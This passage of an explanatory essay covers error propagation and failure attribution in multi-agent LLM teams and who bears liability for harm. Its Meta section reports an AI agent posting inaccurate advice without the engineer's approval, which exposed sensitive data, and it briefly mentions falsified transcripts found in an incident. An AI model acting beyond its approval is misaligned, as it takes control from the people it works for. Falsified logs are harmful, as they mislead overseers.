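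However, the checks did not work independently. Together they caught 76.9 per cent of the errors, so 23.1 per cent escaped all three, more than double the share that would have escaped independent checks. The first check caught 75.4 per cent, and the other two added only 1.5 points. If the checks had been independent, the other two would have caught 57 per cent of the errors that the first one missed, but they caught about 6 per cent. All three checks used the same program, so a number in a format that the program couldn't match at the first handoff probably got past it again later. Only 16.2 per cent of the planted errors remained in the final reports, presumably because the agents dropped some that no check had caught.

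The escape probability of 89.3 per cent greatly overstates how much harder errors were to catch in prose. Only about a quarter of the planted numbers were still in the text by the third check, so it had far fewer errors to find. As a share of the errors still present, the three checks caught roughly 78, 74 and 43 per cent. Prose did make errors harder to catch, but these rates do not support Singh and Pawar's claim that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative.

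Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, because a single check on the final report left 58.4 per cent of the errors in place. The comparison is unfair because the final check could report errors but not correct them. In the first experiment, a similar program caught 67.1 per cent of the errors in the reviewer's output, so a final check that sent the report back for correction might have done much better. In 87 of the 266 cases where an early check caught an error, the next agent dropped the wrong number without putting in the right one.

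### Five stages at 95 per cent

People often estimate a pipeline's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its stages. If each of five stages is right 95 per cent of the time, the calculation gives 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

One of the two assumptions behind this calculation is that the stages fail independently. If all five failed on the same difficult tasks, the pipeline would still succeed 95 per cent of the time. If each failed on different tasks, it would succeed 75 per cent of the time, so the calculation is close to the worst case.

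The other assumption is that no stage ever repairs an earlier mistake. A slightly longer formula drops it. Let r be the chance that the work is right when it reaches a stage, p the chance that the stage keeps right work right, and c the chance that it repairs wrong work. The chance that the work is right afterwards is

r′ = p · r + c · (1 − r)

The first term covers correct work that stays correct, and the second covers incorrect work that the stage repairs. Setting c to zero gives the simple multiplication again. The table starts with a correct input (r = 1) and compares no repair with a repair rate of 0.3.

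| Stages | p = 0.95, c = 0 | p = 0.95, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 81.5% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 85.7% |

Five stages now give about 87 per cent, even though each stage repairs fewer than a third of the mistakes it receives. The difference is much larger in long pipelines. Without repair, reliability keeps falling towards zero. With repair, it levels off where a stage spoils as much right work as it repairs wrong work, at

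r = c / (c + 1 − p) = 0.3 / 0.35 ≈ 0.857

Work that starts below this level improves as it passes through the pipeline. If the input were right half the time, the same five stages would raise its accuracy to about 82 per cent.

A higher repair rate doesn't help if the agent achieves it by changing everything, including correct work. Suppose an agent repairs half of the wrong work it receives (c = 0.5) but preserves only 85 per cent of the correct work (p = 0.85). After five such stages, the work is correct 77 per cent of the time, the same as after five careful stages that repair nothing.

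The formula also treats a mistake as equally easy to repair at every stage, which Singh and Pawar's results make doubtful. If c were 0.3 at the second stage and then fell to 0.15, 0.05 and 0, the chance of a correct result after five stages would be 80 per cent instead of 87. These values are invented and show only how much the result depends on p and c. A developer would have to measure both for a particular team and task.

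### Chains that seemed to reduce errors

Other researchers have measured mistakes that models make by themselves. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent read the original prompt and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own.

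The researchers split each answer into separate claims and gave every claim a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and the judgement of a language model. They defined the amplification factor as the last agent's average score divided by the first agent's. In chains of three, it was

0.272 / 0.422 ≈ 0.644

A value below 1 means that the score fell along the chain, in this case by about 36 per cent.

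But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. If we treat the shortfall from perfect accuracy as the error, it grew from 0.211 to 0.231, an amplification factor of 1.09. The same chains reduced errors by one measure and slightly increased them by another. This may be because the comparison with reference facts penalises any claim without a close match, even a true one. An agent can lower the score by deleting an unusual claim, without correcting anything. Jamshidi and colleagues describe a trade-off between suppressing hallucinations and preserving facts.

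A change in average accuracy also can't show how much the agents repaired. Suppose accuracy is the share of claims that are right, and it falls from 0.789 to 0.769 over two handoffs. This would happen if the agents kept 98.7 per cent of right claims at each handoff and repaired nothing. It would also happen if they repaired 30 per cent of wrong claims but kept only 90.4 per cent of right ones. The second team changes far more of the claims it receives, and a developer would want to improve it in a different way.

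### Separating repair from damage

Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat these effects separately. They distinguish three things that can happen when one agent reads another's answer:

- Propagation: the sender is wrong and the receiver adopts the error.
- Correction: the sender is wrong and the receiver gets the answer right.
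- Override: the sender is right and the receiver replaces the answer with a wrong one.

In the formula for a pipeline, c is the rate of correction, and overrides are one reason why p is below 1.

Their method, Interaction-Effect Propagation (IE-Prop), estimates the risk that a receiver is wrong after it has answered. A model reads the task, both agents' roles and both outputs, and estimates two effects of the exchange. One effect, d_right, applies if the sender was right, and the other, d_wrong, applies if the sender was wrong. Since nobody yet knows which is the case, the method weights the effects by q, the estimated risk that the sender was wrong:

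log-odds that the receiver is wrong = b + (1 − q) · d_right + q · d_wrong

Here b is the estimate based on the receiver's own signs of uncertainty, such as its stated confidence. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a risk of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) corresponds to log-odds of −1.39.

Suppose b is −1.39, which corresponds to a 20 per cent risk of error for the receiver, and the receiver rejected the sender's answer. Rejecting a right answer is harmful, so d_right is set to 2, and rejecting a wrong one is helpful, so d_wrong is set to −1. If the sender had a 10 per cent risk of being wrong, the receiver's risk rises from 20 to 58 per cent. If the sender had a 90 per cent risk, the receiver's risk falls from 20 to 11 per cent. An earlier method, PropUQ-MAS, could not represent the second case properly, because under that method a higher risk for the sender could never lower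 the receiver's risk.

Ganguly and colleagues tested IE-Prop on teams of four small Qwen3 models, using three layouts and three sets of questions. They measured its AUROC, which is how often it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk than a right one. Guessing scores 0.5. IE-Prop beat an established baseline by about 0.05 on average. In sequential teams, tracking risk over several steps raised the score by about 0.03. With the smallest model on medical questions, however, IE-Prop scored between 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

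These scores measure how well the method ranks answers by risk, so a developer can't use them as the correction and override rates in the pipeline formula. Because the method needs the receiver's output, it can flag an answer for review but can't stop the receiver from making the mistake.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

*From Local Errors to System Failures* bases its predictions on a more controlled design. The researchers ran each task twice under the same conditions, except that they planted an error in one run. A language model compared the two runs and rated the difference in each agent's input and output from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error.

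The method, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), uses these ratings to estimate how much the planted error and other agents' messages change each agent's input, and how much a change in that input changes the agent's output. It then combines the estimates along the routes that messages took.

In the simplest case, with one kind of error and one chain of agents, the method multiplies the initial difference by each agent's effect on it. Suppose a planted error changes the first agent's input by 0.8, the first agent's output changes half as much as its input, and the second agent's output changes 0.6 times as much as the first's. The final difference is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.24. If messages reach an agent by several routes, the method adds their contributions.

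The researchers fitted REPA on one set of tasks and tested it on another. They compared the predicted and measured effects of errors using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings of the conditions match and about 0 when they are unrelated. REPA averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models, versus 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final output.

That is a large improvement in ranking, but REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect, with a mean error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the regression. The ratings behind these results are also uncertain. The researchers later found that the rating model agreed fairly well with stronger models about factual errors, but they say this check doesn't validate the earlier ratings. Moreover, REPA predicts changes in the output, and a large change doesn't always make the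 final answer wrong.

### The 17-fold amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the largest figures for error amplification. It compared single agents with several kinds of team and reported that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central orchestrator amplified them 4.4 times. The paper's original version defined error amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by a single agent's.

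The figures can't measure that. According to a later revision, single agents succeeded on 46.6 per cent of tasks, so they failed on 53.4 per cent. Even a team that failed every time would have a ratio of only 1.87. The ratios implied by the actual success rates are much smaller:

| | Success rate | Failure rate | Failure rate relative to a single agent | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
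| Single agent | 46.6% | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |

A general argument leads to the same conclusion. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if n independent agents each have the same chance of error, and any one error spoils the result, the team can fail at most n times as often as one agent. The paper cites the 17.2 figure with this result, but the main comparison by Kim and colleagues used teams of at most four agents, for which the limit is no higher than four times.

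The revision now describes the figures as "trace-level" amplification, derived from an analysis of the tokens in the run logs, and treats the failure ratio as a separate, task-level measure. So 17.2 describes what happened during the runs and does not mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

It doesn't measure error propagation between the workers either, since the independent agents exchanged no messages and a final step combined their results. The rate of factual errors was 4.6 per cent higher for independent teams than for a single agent, and on average 22.7 per cent lower for teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work.

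The trace-level figure also had no statistically significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination (p = 0.658). They suggest that efficiency and the extra work of coordination explain the differences between teams better than error propagation does.

### Why the results disagree

The studies measured different things under different conditions, so their ratios can't go on one scale.

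| Study | Source of the errors | What later agents could read | What the main result compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pawar | Planted numbers | The previous agent's text | Planted errors caught or still present |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | The prompt and all earlier answers | The last agent's score and the first's |
| *From Local Errors to System Failures* | Planted errors | Depended on the layout | Predicted and measured changes in the output |
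| Ganguly and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Depended on the layout | Estimated risk and actual correctness |
| Kim and colleagues | The models' own mistakes | Nothing from other workers, in independent teams | Logs of teams and of single agents |

The third column probably explains much of the difference between the first two studies. A model that reads a false statement about photosynthesis may know the right answer from its training, and Jamshidi and colleagues also gave every agent the original prompt. The writer in Singh and Pawar's pipeline had only the analyst's text, which contained nothing that could reveal Boeing's true costs, so the writer might have found the number implausible but couldn't have corrected it.

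The experiments with REPA offer some support for this explanation. When a planted error reached every agent through the shared task, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When it reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents still had a correct version of the task, but they also received fewer copies of the error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. *From Spark to Fire* reports that the agents' layout also affects how quickly an error spreads.

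Even if every study had used the same agents, some could have found that adding an agent reduces errors and others that it increases them, because the work started at different levels of quality. With p = 0.95 and c = 0.3, one more agent raises work that is 70 per cent right to about 76 per cent, but lowers work that is 95 per cent right to about 92 per cent.

Following only planted errors creates a different bias. Singh and Pawar measured how often a wrong number survived, but their survival rates leave out right numbers that the analyst or the writer made wrong. Jamshidi and colleagues' averages include both corrections and new errors but can't separate them. Measuring p and c directly would require checking the same claims before and after each handoff, including claims that were initially right.

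## Finding the agent at fault in the log of a failed run

When a group of agents returns a wrong answer, the developer needs to know which agent made the mistake and at which step, to rewrite that agent's instructions or give it a better tool. Average rates of repair and damage are little help with a single failure. Researchers call finding the agent and the step failure attribution, and people mostly do it by hand, reading the log from beginning to end.

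Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could do the reading instead. They built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each a small team for a single question, with logs of at most ten steps. People designed the other system, Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of five agents with logs of up to 130 steps.

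Three experts read the logs and recorded which agent was mainly responsible, at which step, and why. This took them 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. To judge an agent that browsed the web, for example, they had to visit the same pages and check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own annotations. When they voted on one another's uncertain cases, disagreement between two experts ranged from 9 to 50 per cent. They discussed these cases until they agreed, so every log has a single official answer, even where the experts had first disagreed.

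### The decisive error

A run may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. Zhang and colleagues pick out the ones that mattered with a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that step with a correct one, leave the earlier steps as they were, adjust the later ones so that they are correct too, and call the result τ(i,t). The mistake was a decisive error if

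Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If a run has several decisive errors, the dataset names the earliest.

That last rule matters a lot, as the catering company from the oat milk example shows. Suppose that on 9 March it needs 1,000 kilos of rice. A researcher agent looks up prices, a planner chooses the supplier, and a buyer places the order. The buyer has a standing instruction to check any price more than a week old.

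| Step | Agent | Entry in the log | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researcher | "Supplier A: £1.10 a kilo (list of 2 February). Supplier B: £1.30 a kilo (list of 6 March)." | Use supplier A's list of 2 March, which gives £1.60 |
| 2 | Planner | "Buy 1,000 kilos from supplier A at £1.10." | Include the date of the price |
| 3 | Buyer | Orders 1,000 kilos from supplier A, which charges £1,600 | Check a price that has no date |

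The company pays £300 more than supplier B would have charged, and correcting any one of the three steps would have prevented this. With the March list, the planner would have chosen supplier B. With the date in its brief, the buyer would have seen that the price was five weeks old and looked it up. The buyer could also have looked it up anyway, since a price without a date may be of any age. The set of decisive errors, C(τ), therefore contains all three:

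C(τ) = {(researcher, 1), (planner, 2), (buyer, 3)}

Under the rule in Who&When, the researcher is at fault because it acted first. Other rules are just as easy to defend. The buyer is at fault if responsibility falls on the last agent that could have stopped the loss, since it could have looked up the current price before ordering. Another rule would pick the agent whose mistake was easiest to avoid, which is the planner, because it only had to copy a date. In the AI Village, the choice of rule also determines whether the fault lies with o3, which invented the mailing list, or Sonnet, which made a file for it.

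The counterfactual test can also understate the fault of later agents, because it corrects their steps too. Suppose this buyer never checks prices, whatever its instructions. Passing on the date would then have changed nothing, but the planner's omission would still count as decisive, because the test replaces the buyer's steps with correct ones. Taken literally, the test makes the first mistake in almost any failed run the decisive one, even if a later agent repaired it. The annotators seem to have applied the test less literally and chosen the mistakes they judged most severe. A stricter test would correct one step, let the real agents continue from there, and repeat this several times, since a language model may respond differently each time.

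### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first that it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

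They ran each method on both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question. The table shows each method's average over these four conditions.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best results, 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, come from different methods. The result for the step is less than three percentage points better than chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs the whole log to see how the agents affected one another, but then has trouble finding one detail in so much text. Reading step by step keeps its attention on the detail, but the model has to decide before it has read how the run ended. In the rice order, it would pick step 1 only if it guessed that supplier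 A had issued a newer list, which isn't recorded in the log.

Accuracy fell as logs got longer, and the model almost never found the right step in Magentic-One's logs of 93 to 130 steps. It found the right step in 12.3 per cent of Magentic-One's logs when it first named an agent from the whole log and then went step by step through only that agent's actions, compared with 7.9 per cent for the step-by-step method alone. The combined method used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, reached 13.8 per cent with the step-by-step method, while DeepSeek R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o.

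Naming the right agent may not narrow the search much. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent can act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step. If a web-browsing agent took forty of the steps, the developer still has forty steps to check.

The verdicts were more useful taken together than individually. Across Magentic-One's logs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer could use such a count to decide which agent to improve first, although a model that blamed the web-browsing agent by default would also have identified it correctly.

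### Results and datasets from 2026

The models in those tests are now old, and later results are better. In *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the right step in 22 to 27 per cent of the Who&When logs and the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent, depending on which of three models was used. *DeFA* used this method as a baseline for a newer one, so these figures are not an upper limit.

They also can't be compared directly with the 14.2 per cent. *DeFA* pools all 184 logs, about two-thirds of which are short ones from the generated teams, whereas the 2025 average gives the long and short logs equal weight as groups. When the GPT-4o results are pooled in the same way, the model identifies the right step in about 13 per cent of logs without the correct answer to the question and 20 per cent with it. The improvement is therefore real but modest. If a guess within three steps of the right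 one counts as correct, the newer figure rises to about 60 per cent, but in a log of ten steps that margin can cover seven.

Some researchers now train models specifically to find the agent at fault. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a small Qwen3 model further trained on about 2,500 failed runs labeled with the decisive step.

A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, does not rely on experts' judgement about what would have happened if a step had been corrected. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping those that then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs from 15 frameworks, in which the agent and step at fault are known. The method is closer to a true experiment than reading a log and imagining a correction, though a run might occasionally have failed by chance rather than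 because of the inserted error.

The way these clean labels are made builds in a preference for the earliest error. Suppose the February price is inserted into a version of the rice order that went well. If the buyer notices the date and checks, the run succeeds and is dropped from the dataset. If the planner and the buyer both miss the problem, the run stays in and the researcher is labeled as the agent at fault, although two other agents had a chance to prevent the loss. The dataset also lacks runs in which three agents each made an independent mistake, though real failures often look like that.

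*BLADE* (2026) covers both natural and inserted errors, under conditions closer to those a developer faces. It withholds the correct answer to the original question from the methods it compares, and it removes notes left over from constructing the data that would have revealed where the error was. With GPT-4o, withholding the correct answer had cut the step-by-step method's accuracy on short logs from 25.5 to 15.3 per cent. A team of agents in daily use usually has no correct answer to compare with, so the lower figure is more relevant.

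Another approach doesn't label a single agent as the culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several annotations of the same failure and asks models to explain each faulty step and say what the agent should have done. Another model then rates the explanations from 1 to 10. For the rice order, this could yield three faults and three corrections, which would help a developer more than blaming only the researcher.

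### Which agent, and on whose behalf

Identifying the agent at fault doesn't establish who authorised it to act. In their 2026 report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies the person or organisation that authorised the agent's action. Suppose the buying agent placed an order through an account that three managers share. Even if everyone agrees that the agent should have checked the price, the company may be unable to tell which manager it was acting for.

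Principal attribution can also fail if an agent works for several people and its log doesn't record whose task it was doing, or if nobody linked the agent to a named owner. Reid and colleagues think organisations can close these gaps with existing technology. Liability law determines what the owner then owes to anyone harmed.

It is hard to establish which agent caused a failure, partly because each agent's context holds only part of what happened. For example, if a planner's brief tells a buyer agent to choose supplier A, the choice looks like the buyer's own to anyone who hasn't seen the brief. When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation keeps its own logs, and there may be no way to combine them.

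A complete record may still be hard to interpret. Experts disagreed about the Who&When logs, which contained the full conversations, so Reid and colleagues seem too hopeful in describing both problems as a matter of better record-keeping. Records designed for tracing might make the job easier, but someone would still have to choose among several decisive errors. Logs are also not always reliable. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, reported in August 2026 that they had found falsified transcripts in an incident.

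The remaining obstacle is harm that has no decisive step because it arose from many actions that were each reasonable. Suppose ten schools' agents each order 30 litres of milk at once from a warehouse that holds 200. The orders exceed the stock by 100 litres, but no agent made a mistake, and cancelling any one order would still leave 270 litres on order. Reid and colleagues conclude that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. Like Thompson, they advise organisations to decide in advance who will answer for what.

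### Both factories, or neither

Logicians have formalized these situations, starting from the principle, named by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) interpret this strictly, holding an agent responsible for an outcome only if it had some action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever the others did.

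In an example from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, two factories each decide whether to pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. If both pollute, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back. In this literature, diffusion of responsibility means that more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. Here, it means each factory can blame the other.

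Suppose that waste from either factory is enough to kill the fish. If both pollute, neither could have saved the fish alone, so by the strict definition neither is responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap. Their example is a prisoner on death row who escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither one's support would have guaranteed the prisoner's life. The gap remains even if they decide in turn, because the board goes first and can't be sure of the governor's support, and the governor can't overrule the board's refusal. The ten milk orders have the same structure.

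### Why a shared decision spreads responsibility

Naumov and Tao (2025) prove in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* that when the members of a group decide in turn, two agents can be kept from ever sharing responsibility for an outcome only if one agent always ends up with complete control. However the decision goes, at some point one agent must be able to bring about any of the possible outcomes by itself. Earlier choices in effect determine only which agent that will be, so Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship. In a group of two, one member must be a dictator from the start. If everyone in a group has a real say over the outcome, more than one agent will therefore be responsible in at least some cases.

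For example, suppose a planner can either cancel an order or send it to a buyer, which can then place it or cancel it. If the buyer places the order, both agents could have prevented it. To avoid this overlap, the designer has to take away the planner's power to cancel anything the buyer could cancel later. The planner then has no influence over whether the order goes ahead.

The proof uses a strict definition of responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for an outcome, good or bad, if it could have guaranteed a different one. It also assumes that the agents act one at a time, that each knows every earlier move, and that the outcome depends only on their choices, not on chance. Teams of language models often violate these assumptions, since the models may work at the same time, respond unpredictably, or see only a summary of what came before.

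Naumov and Tao point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion of responsibility without needing a dictator, because people vote without knowing one another's choices. But in a vote among three people, no single voter can guarantee a different result, so by the strict definition nobody is responsible for the result.

Jiang and Naumov reach a more encouraging result by counting only responsibility for bad outcomes. In their version, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and they find many arrangements with exactly one responsible agent for every bad outcome. In one example, a dance team is disqualified unless a woman and a man wear the same colour. Bob and Charles choose their costumes first, and Ann chooses last. She can always match one of the men, but neither man can make sure that she does, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. A designer can work this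 out by hand for three dancers, but Jiang and Naumov show that checking a large team for such a property belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method.

The strict definition also changes who is responsible for the rice order, from the researcher under the rule in Who&When to the buyer alone. Even if the researcher had used the right list, the planner or the buyer could still have gone wrong. Only the buyer, who acted last, could have guaranteed that the company did not overpay. If each agent could also have stopped the purchase, all three could have guaranteed this, and all three would be responsible. Naumov and Tao describe the same effect in colonial America, where the assembly, the governor and the king could each block a law and so shared responsibility for every law that passed. Letting every agent halt a run is a sensible safeguard, but it makes it harder to say which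 agent should have halted a run that failed.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

An investigator could divide responsibility among the agents instead of choosing one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) does this with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The calculation fixes each agent's behavior in turn to what it actually did, and assumes that the remaining agents do their best to prevent the harm. An agent's share is how much fixing its behavior raises the probability of harm, averaged over every possible order.

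In Mu and Najib's example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. Braking would have stopped car A with probability 0.8 and car B with probability 0.4. The cars crash only if both keep moving, so if both had braked, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It would have been 0.2 if only A had braked and 0.6 if only B had.

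| Order of commitment | Increase due to A | Increase due to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| B first, then A | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Car A gets the larger share because it was more likely to have been able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk from the ice, which neither car could have removed.

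In the rice order, the loss occurs only once all three agents have committed to their mistakes. Each agent comes last in a third of the possible sequences, so each gets a third of the responsibility, or £100 of the £300. The formula also works for the milk, where no single step was decisive. Six orders come to 180 litres and seven to 210, so the shortage begins when the seventh agent commits. Each agent is seventh in a tenth of the possible sequences, so each gets a tenth of the responsibility.

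Such figures look more exact than they usually are. The formula needs the probability of harm for every combination of agents (8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten), but a log records only the combination that occurred. An investigator would have to estimate the rest, perhaps by running the agents again. Mu and Najib don't claim to have captured moral responsibility, and car A's larger share reflects what it could do on ice, not how carelessly it behaved. Equal shares also don't help a developer decide which agent to change first, even when one mistake would be much easier to fix than the rest, as with the planner's missing date.

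## Who answers for the harm: the Meta incident and liability law

Dividing responsibility among agents doesn't compensate anyone, because an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it. Someone who suffers harm has to find a person or company that is liable. In a March 2026 incident at Meta, the owner of Facebook, there were several candidates for liability, although the incident took place inside one company and involved only one agent.

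### An answer nobody approved

A Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its own answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), which drew on an internal incident report. The advice was inaccurate. A second employee followed it, and for almost two hours engineers could open sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see.

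Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta said nobody had misused user data, and that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

The incident involved only one agent, but the handoff to the second employee had the same structure as a handoff between agents, since the employee acted on a conclusion from someone else's work. An agent with permission to change the same settings could have done the same. The Decoder notes that agent-driven code changes had contributed to a 13-hour outage of one tool at Amazon Web Services the previous December.

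Several people at Meta could be responsible. The engineer started the agent but did not approve its post. The second employee acted on the advice. Somebody built a tool that could post without approval, and somebody decided to let staff use it. The designers of the access controls may also share responsibility, if one employee's mistake was enough to open the data to the wrong people. Under the counterfactual test from Who&When, both the unapproved post and the decision to follow it look decisive, because removing either one would have prevented the exposure.

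### The engineer who should have known better

Meta's public statement focused on the second employee, the engineer who acted on the agent's advice. A spokesperson told The Verge, in remarks quoted by Futurism, that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson said the engineer knew a bot had written the answer, and cited a disclaimer in the footer and the engineer's own reply as evidence. According to the spokesperson, the exposure would not have happened had the engineer "known better, or did other checks".

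This statement may fit a pattern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, whose crew mishandled the aircraft after the autopilot disconnected. She argues that the focus on the operators' errors drew attention away from the design of the systems they operated.

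The second employee had more control than those pilots, who had only a few minutes to understand what was happening. Nothing in the reports suggests that the employee had to act at once, and a warning appeared under the advice. Meta therefore has a reasonable case for holding the employee partly responsible.

The rest of its argument is weaker. A footer that identifies the author as a bot appears under both good and bad advice, so it doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. People often consult a technical forum because they don't know the answer, so "known better" is a poor standard. The agent also did more than answer a question, since it published the answer without approval. Although the employee could have checked the advice, only the company could have made the tool wait for approval.

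People may be inclined to agree with Meta anyway. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people divided responsibility for a morally serious mistake by a team of two. They assigned more of it to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was human, even when judging themselves. The researchers attribute this to the AI seeming to have less freedom to choose, which makes the human look like the one who decided. A second paper found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the system has a manual mode. An approval step could similarly make the approver look responsible for work they had no means of judging.

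*Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports an experiment in which managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents. Some were told that the documents came from an AI tool, and others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. Overall, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those in the Alex-3 group monitored the work 16 per cent less intensively than those in the tool group, and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI.

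A result that appears only in a subgroup is weak evidence. If it holds up, though, managers may do less checking when their companies give agents names and job titles, even though other people will still blame the managers.

### What managers think should happen

In October 2026, the Wharton School and the consultancy GBK Collective published a survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to owners. One question was who should answer for a serious mistake by an AI agent. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the results:

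| Who should answer | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| The employee using the agent | 25% |
| That employee's manager | 25% |
| The company's risk team | 25% |
| The AI vendor | 10% |
| Unsure | 10% |

The shares add up to nearly 100 per cent, so each respondent seems to have chosen one answer, and the survey can't show how many would have preferred to divide the responsibility. It does show that a company can't assume its managers would all hold the same person responsible. Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the study, told Bloomberg that when he raised the question with senior leaders, they most often replied that they had never thought about it, according to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh.

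The same article reports that 48 per cent of the managers let AI do work that a person must approve, and 35 per cent use it only for suggestions or drafts. The other 17 per cent let it act by itself, with monitoring or spot checks. So in most of these workplaces, an employee makes the final decision and is an obvious person to blame.

That employee may not have had much control over how far a mistake could spread. Entrepreneur describes a case at a large American retailer where an employee used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and gives few details. If it is accurate, the employee wrote the faulty instruction, but the retailer had apparently not limited how many customers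 one instruction could reach.

Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, offers a principle in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On this view, an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for its design, while an employee who reviews one case is responsible only for the decision they can really make. At Meta, this would shift attention from the employee who followed the advice to whoever decided what the agent could post. The principle is close to Thompson's proposal to name in advance the people who will answer for defects.

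Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, argues in the same article that a company that lets an agent into its own systems can't blame the vendor for what follows. Vendors obviously benefit from that conclusion. It is reasonable for permissions, since the customer sets them, but a customer can't repair a defect in a model it didn't build.

### When the company blames its chatbot

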